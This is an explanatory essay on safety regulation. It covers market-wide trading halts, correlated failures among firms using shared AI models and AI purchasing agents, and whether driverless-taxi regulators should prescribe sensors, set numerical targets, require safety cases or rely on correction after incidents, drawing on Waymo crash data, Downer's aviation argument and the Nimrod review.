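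The American market-wide system pauses trading for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 has fallen by 7 per cent, and again at 13 per cent. It halted trading on four days in March 2020, and the index did not reach the second threshold on any of them. After a first halt, sellers in China had only two percentage points left before they would be shut out until the next day, while sellers in the United States had six and faced only another short pause. This suggests that a short halt is less likely to cause a rush to sell when the next threshold is much further away, although investors had different reasons to sell in the two crises, which weakens the comparison.

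Trading halts need updating when markets change. US exchanges expected to start overnight trading on 6 December 2026, and the SEC approved price bands for those hours earlier that year. Fewer traders are active at night, so a single large order could move prices further.

### Systems that every firm shares

Sound controls at every trading firm will not keep a market open if the exchange's computers fail. Regulation SCI, which the SEC adopted in 2014, therefore covers exchanges, clearing agencies (which complete trades after the two sides agree to them) and some other trading platforms. These organizations must keep backup systems in a different area and plan to restore their most critical systems within two hours of a widespread disruption and trading by the next business day. They must also test these plans with selected members at least once a year and coordinate the tests across the industry.

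EU trading firms must test every year whether their systems can handle twice the highest volume of messages and trades from the previous six months. The test would reveal a lack of capacity, but not how other firms' programs would react, because each firm runs it separately from the live market.

The SEC proposed in 2023 to extend Regulation SCI to more companies, but LexBlog's *SEC Announces Withdrawal of Proposed Rulemaking Actions* (2025) lists the proposal among those the agency dropped in June 2025. The EU has gone further with its Digital Operational Resilience Act, which since January 2025 has let financial authorities directly oversee technology suppliers they consider critical. The first list of these suppliers, in November 2025, included the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The AWS outage a month earlier had shown how many services can depend on one supplier.

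AI models can create the same dependence in a less visible form. Suppose 40 trading firms use AI models to read company news, and each firm's model badly misreads it on one day in 100. If the errors were independent, ten or more firms would misread the news on the same day about six times in a trillion days. If ten of the firms bought the same model and it misled them all on the same days, this would happen once in 100 days. Even models from different suppliers make correlated errors, so the figure for a market with varied models lies between the two.

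A firm can test its model thoroughly and arrange a second supplier as a fallback, but it cannot discover by examining itself that its competitors have chosen the same two suppliers. Suppose supplier A serves 60 per cent of firms and supplier B serves the other 40 per cent, with spare capacity for another 10 per cent. If A fails and all its customers try to switch to B, half of all firms will have no model, and the surge may disable B as well. A regulator could see the danger if firms had to report which models they depend on and which they would switch to.

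ESMA makes each trading firm fully responsible for the algorithms it buys. The firm must be able to suspend them without the supplier's consent. It should also consider retesting an algorithm whenever someone retrains a machine-learning component, and guard against small adjustments that add up to a large untested change. These expectations address each firm separately, but they are more specific than what the AI Act requires of most deployers. The Act does not currently classify AI-based trading as high-risk.

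### AI agents without an exchange

AI agents that buy goods, book services and negotiate for different companies can affect one another much as trading programs do. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) sorts the possible failures into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. Of the seven risk factors it lists, network effects and destabilising dynamics most closely match what happened in the flash crash.

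Suppose 20 hospitals use AI agents to buy saline. Each normally orders 100 cartons a day, and the only factory can make 2,400. A website publishes the total ordered each day. The agents treat rising orders as a sign of a coming shortage, so when the total rises by some percentage, each agent raises its next order by twice that percentage.

One day, an agent orders 200 cartons by mistake, which raises the total by 5 per cent to 2,100. The next day every agent orders 10 per cent more, and the day after that 20 per cent more, which brings the total to 2,772. The hospitals have created a shortage although their patients need no more saline than before. If the agents had instead raised their orders by half the previous day's percentage increase, each increase would have been smaller than the last and the total would have levelled off at about 2,200.

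A limit of 150 cartons per hospital, the equivalent of a pre-trade control, would delay the shortage by only one day. The other 19 agents would still be ordering fewer than 150 cartons each when the total passed 2,400. Someone would have to pause or ration all the orders together, which is much harder than halting trading in a stock.

| What a stock market has | How it helps | The hospitals' agents |
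|---|---|---|
| A common venue, or several under the same rules | A halt reaches every buyer and seller | May order through wholesalers, websites or email |
| Identities | Staff can trace an order to a firm and an algorithm | May appear only as an account name |
| Complete records | Investigators can put events in order | Leave logs with many companies, in different formats |
| An authority able to pause everyone | One decision stops the feedback | Answer to 20 hospitals, each of which can stop only its own |

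Stock markets acquired all of this gradually. In 2010, the New York Stock Exchange could slow its own trading but not its competitors', and investigators took almost five months to publish their findings. The SEC did not order the industry to build a single record of all orders until 2012.

The controls inside firms are the easiest to transfer to AI agents because they do not require a common venue. A company can limit its agent's total spending, including purchases by any agents it delegates to, as ESMA expects with parent and child orders. Reaching the limit should switch the agent off until a named person restarts it. Companies could also give each agent a credential that they can cancel immediately and that identifies who is responsible for the agent. The factory could then recognise that 20 similar orders came from 20 different hospitals using the same model, and call one of the hospitals.

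A market-wide pause transfers less well to agents. Payment networks, cloud companies and model suppliers can each stop many agents at once, but none can stop them all. Stopping agents could also do serious harm. When an exchange halts a stock for five minutes, everybody keeps the shares and money they had, but halting every agent that runs on a popular model might leave a hospital without saline and other tasks half done. Before any authority could safely use such a power, the companies that run the agents would have to specify what each agent does when stopped and which ones must keep running.

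## Should regulators prescribe safeguards or demand proof of safety?

Financial regulators specify when exchanges must pause trading, while the UN rules for driverless vehicles mostly require manufacturers to make a convincing case that their cars are safe. Regulators can also set a numerical limit on failures, or allow a product onto the market and require fixes after accidents. Most industries combine these approaches, but the emphasis matters because a product can pass under one and fail under another.

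Suppose a company wants to run driverless taxis whose only sensors are cameras. A low sun can dazzle a camera, whereas radar and lidar send out their own signals and mostly keep working. The regulator is considering whether to require a second type of sensor on every driverless vehicle.

### Four answers to the sensor question

Under a prescriptive rule, the company must fit the second sensor before its taxis may carry anyone. An inspector can check this in minutes. The rule applies before the first accident, and it does not depend on the company's honesty or on the regulator's understanding of the software. But the company could fit a cheap radar and let its software ignore the readings. The cars in the Uber and Cruise accidents had several types of sensor, and in both cases the software mishandled what the sensors detected. The rule would also stay in force if cameras improved enough to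 make the radar pointless. A regulator could avoid some of these problems by prescribing a test instead of a part. For example, it could dazzle the cameras on a track and fail any taxi that does not stop for a dummy pedestrian.

A regulator who sets a numerical target, such as at most one death per 100 million miles, leaves the choice of sensors to the company. A taxi that uses only cameras is allowed to operate if it meets the target. The target measures what the public cares about, and engineers may find that a better camera saves more lives for the money than a radar. But it is hard to tell whether the taxi meets the target, because deaths per mile are rare even with human drivers.

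If the regulator asks for a safety case, the company must explain why its taxi is safe when the sun is low. It might add a radar, keep the taxis parked around sunrise and sunset, or show that they slow down in time. The answer can differ between companies and cities. The company's engineers know the design better than any regulator, and writing the case can make them consider dangers that no rule mentions. But they also want approval, which gives them a reason to look for favourable evidence.

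The regulator could instead let the taxis operate and rely on crash reports, recalls and lawsuits. Nobody then has to predict whether the sensor matters, and the threat of paying compensation encourages the company to act on what it knows. But people get hurt first, and the pattern may take a long time to appear. Suppose taxis face a low sun on 1 per cent of their miles, and the missing sensor doubles the rate of injury crashes there, from 0.67 to 1.34 per million miles. Investigators would need about 1.5 billion miles of driving, 15 million of them in low sun, to have a good chance of detecting the problem. Over that distance, they would expect about twenty low-sun injury crashes instead of ten. Once they found it, the company would have to fit a sensor to every taxi, which is much harder than updating software.

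### Why testing cannot settle very low failure rates

Let *p* be the chance of a failure in any one mile. If miles are independent, the chance of driving *n* miles without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below *p*, a tester must drive enough miles without a failure that a fleet with rate *p* would have only a 5 per cent chance of doing the same. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives *n* = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − *p*), which is about 3 ÷ *p* when *p* is small.

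In 2013, 1.09 people died per 100 million miles driven on American roads. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculated that autonomous cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their fatality rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance. Every death during the test would increase the distance required.

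| Deaths during the test | Miles needed to rule out the human rate with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million |
| 1 | 435 million |
| 2 | 578 million |
| 3 | 711 million |

These distances would show that the cars are safer than the average driver, but not by how much. The fleet would have to drive about 1.4 billion miles without a death to show that the cars cause at most a fifth as many deaths. If the cars were about as safe as human drivers, estimating their death rate to within 20 per cent would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. Kalra and Paddock point out that safer cars are harder to assess because they have fewer failures to count.

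Testing can still expose a bad system quickly. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested the open-source driving system Autoware.Universe in simulation and on a track. It had 6 of the 14 skills they tested for and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as human drivers. A regulator could reject such a system within days. Passing would be much weaker evidence than failing, because a road test can demonstrate basic driving skills but not how safe a vehicle is, according to testimony from RAND, the research institute that published *Driving to Safety*.

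### What the driverless mileage shows

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's taxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, according to Waymo, which is almost the distance that Kalra and Paddock calculated. But those miles include at least one fatal crash. In January 2025, a human-driven SUV crashed at high speed into vehicles waiting at a red light in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and one person died. Understanding AI's *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers* describes this as the first fatal crash involving a fully driverless vehicle and says Waymo was not at fault.

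At the 2013 national rate, about three people would have died over that distance. A fleet with that rate would have one death or none about one time in five, so a count that low would not prove that Waymo's taxis are less deadly than human drivers. Waymo agrees that it has too few miles to judge deaths separately. Less severe crashes are common enough to compare with those of human drivers.

| Crashes over 271.3 million miles | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
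|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | about 58 | about 3 | 95% |
| Any reported injury | about 1,020 | about 180 | 82% |
| Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Injury crashes with pedestrians | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Injury crashes in which one vehicle runs into the back of another | 169 | 88 | 48% |

The smaller reduction in rear-end crashes probably reflects other drivers' behaviour. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 recent crashes that caused an injury or set off an airbag, and found that many involved serious mistakes by other drivers. Deaths can be even harder to attribute. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reports that in August 2026 a car in Dallas hit a man and threw him against a Waymo in the opposite lane. A regulator with a numerical target would have to decide whether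 to count such a death.

Independent researchers found similar reductions. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body, examined about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and counted only crashes that a reasonable person would report to the police. Its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 68 per cent fewer crashes overall and 81 per cent fewer injury crashes. The age of the human-driven cars does not explain the difference either. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's taxis had 90 per cent fewer injury claims than recent models with driver assistance, according to a study cited in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026).

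This is strong evidence that Waymo's taxis injure fewer people on the streets where they operate. It does not cover motorways or snow, and a taxi that blocks an ambulance without hitting anything does not appear in crash statistics. Waymo's taxis carry cameras, radar and lidar, so their record cannot show how well they would have done with cameras alone. Comparing them with a camera-only fleet would require that fleet's mileage, but IIHS found that only Waymo publishes its driverless miles. Consumer Reports' proposal that crash reports include mileage would help, especially if companies also broke the figures down by sensor type and driving conditions.

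### When the software changes

Waymo combines results from all its software releases over the 271 million miles, because dividing them would leave too few crashes in each group for a reliable comparison. A new release could behave differently from all the previous ones.

Suppose an update raises the rate of serious-injury crashes tenfold, from 0.01 to 0.1 per million miles, in a fleet that drives 4 million miles a week. The company would expect 0.4 such crashes in the first week and would have a 67 per cent chance of seeing none. To rule out such an increase with 95 per cent confidence, it would need about 30 million crash-free miles, which would take seven and a half weeks, and it might have replaced the software again by then.

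Past miles still provide some evidence that an updated system is safe. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites a comparison of Waymo's first 7.1 million driverless miles that found 80 per cent fewer injury crashes, close to the 82 per cent at 271.3 million. The reduction has lasted through years of updates and expansion, which suggests that the company's process for approving releases works. That evidence would be much weaker if the company changed how it tests software, or if a release removed the lidar. A regulator could therefore allow small updates on the basis of past miles but require large ones to start with a few vehicles or under restricted conditions.

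### Why airliners are an exception

By the same rule, testing whether an aircraft meets aviation's limit of one failure per billion flight hours would take 3 billion flight hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years for one aircraft flying continuously. No such test is possible, and calculations based on redundancy assume that failures are independent. Downer (2017), in *The Aviation Paradox*, therefore asks why airliners in service have still proved about as reliable as the calculations predicted.

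His answer is that the calculations are not the real source of the knowledge. Manufacturers have refined one basic design for almost seventy years, so regulators can judge a new airliner by the record of its predecessors. Three things make this possible:

- *Service experience.* Thousands of similar aircraft fly for many hours a day, which reveals failures that tests miss.
- *Learning from accidents.* Two de Havilland Comets broke up in the 1950s after cracks formed at the corners of their rectangular windows. Pressure tests had not revealed the problem, and airliners have had rounded windows ever since.
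- *Stable designs.* Lessons from old aircraft apply to new ones only if the two are similar. Manufacturers waited until military aircraft had used electronic flight controls and composite materials for decades before adopting them.

Downer uses Concorde as a test because its design departed radically from the standard one. It made about 50,000 flights with one fatal crash, which he considers roughly ten times worse than the record of conventional airliners. But one crash is weak evidence, since by the usual statistical method the true rate could be anywhere from about one in 9,000 flights to one in 2 million. The 737 MAX also fits his argument, because the long record of earlier 737s revealed little about the new software that caused its crashes.

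AI systems could meet two of the three conditions faster than aircraft did. A popular driving system or software agent quickly accumulates experience, and after an accident its developer can correct every copy within days. Stability is harder to achieve, because retraining a model can change its behaviour in ways nobody intended. Developers could keep other parts of the system stable while the model changes, such as the sensors, the emergency braking and the limits on what an agent may do. Years of use would then provide evidence about those parts.

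Even this approach works only for failures frequent enough to learn from. Downer contrasts airliners with nuclear reactors, which are too few and too varied for their service record to confirm engineers' reliability predictions. The same problem applies to an AI failure that might happen once in decades and kill thousands, and society could not accept the accidents needed to learn about it.

### Safety cases after the Nimrod

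On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, probably because fuel had leaked onto a hot pipe. All 14 people on board died. The manufacturer BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence had drawn up a safety case for the Nimrod between 2001 and 2005.

The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, who investigated for the government, found in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that a careful safety case would have exposed the danger. But many of those involved assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for over 30 years, so the work became a paperwork exercise to confirm what they already believed. BAE left more than 40 per cent of the hazards unresolved and did not make this clear when it handed over the work.

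The assumption that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown safely resembles Downer's argument, but that argument depends on a stable design. Engineers had added more hot-air pipes and mid-air refuelling after the Nimrod entered service, so much of its safe flying predated those changes. Leveson argues more generally that people whose task is to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is.

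Defenders of safety cases propose three remedies, the first of which is independent review. The defence company QinetiQ was supposed to give independent advice on the Nimrod's safety case, but Haddon-Cave found that it had not read BAE's reports. Reviewers therefore also need time, expertise and the authority to refuse approval.

Another remedy is to require the company to list what could make each important claim false and explain how it looked for such evidence. For the camera-only taxi, the company would have to include every recorded occasion when the sun was low and the software detected a pedestrian late. A reviewer could then look for missing occasions, which is easier than judging a general statement that the cameras work well.

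The company can also keep the safety case up to date by linking its claims to measurements. If it claims that the taxi detects 99.9 per cent of pedestrians in time when the sun is low, but monitoring shows that the taxi detects only 99.5 per cent, the company must stop operating it in those conditions until the problem is fixed. The regulator should approve the threshold in advance, because the rule would have little value if the company could quietly change it.

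Haddon-Cave recommended keeping safety cases but making them shorter and renaming them "risk cases", so that the people writing them would not start by assuming that the system was safe. These changes address the faults he found, but there is little direct evidence of how many accidents safety cases prevent, whether or not these changes are made.

### Can a regulator enforce a rule about the whole system?

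All four approaches can miss harm that arises between products. Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, argues that this is a basic flaw in AI rules that sort systems by risk, because they treat risk as a property of one system and assume that companies will obey without otherwise changing their behaviour. He imagines a company that splits a high-risk hiring system into smaller ones that each fall below the legal threshold and pass their audits, but still discriminate when used together.

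The hospital example, in which three suppliers each met their duties, supports the general point. The hiring example is weaker because it is invented and the EU's AI Act already treats CV-sorting software as high-risk.

Judge and Elahi's *Regulation fit-for-complexity* describes a power cut in Britain in August 2019. Lightning triggered a response in the electricity network that worked as intended and disconnected over a million customers for about 45 minutes. The disturbance also tripped the control systems of 60 commuter trains, half of which could not restart until a technician arrived, and the railways cancelled 371 trains. Judge and Elahi argue that laws deal poorly with such events because they depend on predictable causes and clear responsibility, and they favour rules that regulators can adapt.

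Paz proposes that regulators map how the actors affect one another, simulate a policy before adopting it, treat rules as provisional and measure results across the whole system. These are reasonable aims, but no regulator could enforce them as written, because Paz does not specify who must draw the map, what result would count as a failure or what would happen next. Provisional rules also make it hard for a company to know what it must build.

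Regulators could turn some of these ideas into specific duties. For example, a company with more than 100 driverless taxis in a city could be required to simulate a loss of mobile data every year. If the simulation showed more than 5 per cent of its taxis stopping in traffic lanes, the company would have to change their fallback or run fewer of them. These numbers are arbitrary, but an inspector could check whether the company complied. In response to the 2019 power cut, a regulator could also require that trains be able to restart without a technician.

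If a sensor mandate led most companies to buy the same radar, they would all depend on it, as trading firms do when they use the same AI model. The regulator could require companies to report which sensors they use, and make the mandate expire after five years unless new evidence supported it.

### Evidence, cost and who bears the uncertainty

Better data could help settle some of these disagreements by showing how much a second sensor reduces crashes in low sun, how often software updates make driving worse, and whether independent reviewers find dangers that companies have missed. Others would remain even if everyone accepted the same figures, because each approach makes different people bear the consequences of a mistake.

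| Approach | If the second sensor turns out to be unnecessary | If it turns out to be necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Prescribed sensor | Companies and passengers have paid for it | It is already in place |
| Numerical target | Safe camera-only taxis may have to wait for proof | People are hurt while the miles accumulate |
| Safety case | The company has paid for analysis and review | People are hurt if the reviewers miss the danger |
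| Correction after incidents | Nobody has paid for it | People are hurt until the recall, and the company pays afterwards |

Suppose the sensor costs $1,000 and each taxi drives 300,000 miles in its life. The 1.5 billion miles in the earlier example would take 5,000 taxis, so the sensors would cost $5 million and prevent about ten injury crashes, at $500,000 each. Passengers would probably pay for the sensors through their fares, at a third of a cent per mile, while much of the benefit would go to pedestrians and other drivers. Regulators cannot determine from statistics whether it is fair to leave the sensor out, which would save passengers money but leave other people with most of the added risk.

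People can also be hurt while regulators wait for proof. If regulators had demanded proof of a lower death rate before allowing any driverless taxis, Waymo could not have driven the miles that now provide evidence about injuries. Waymo estimates that human drivers would have had 841 more injury crashes over the same distance. But nobody knew that when the service began, and the same permissive policy also allowed Cruise's taxis on the road.
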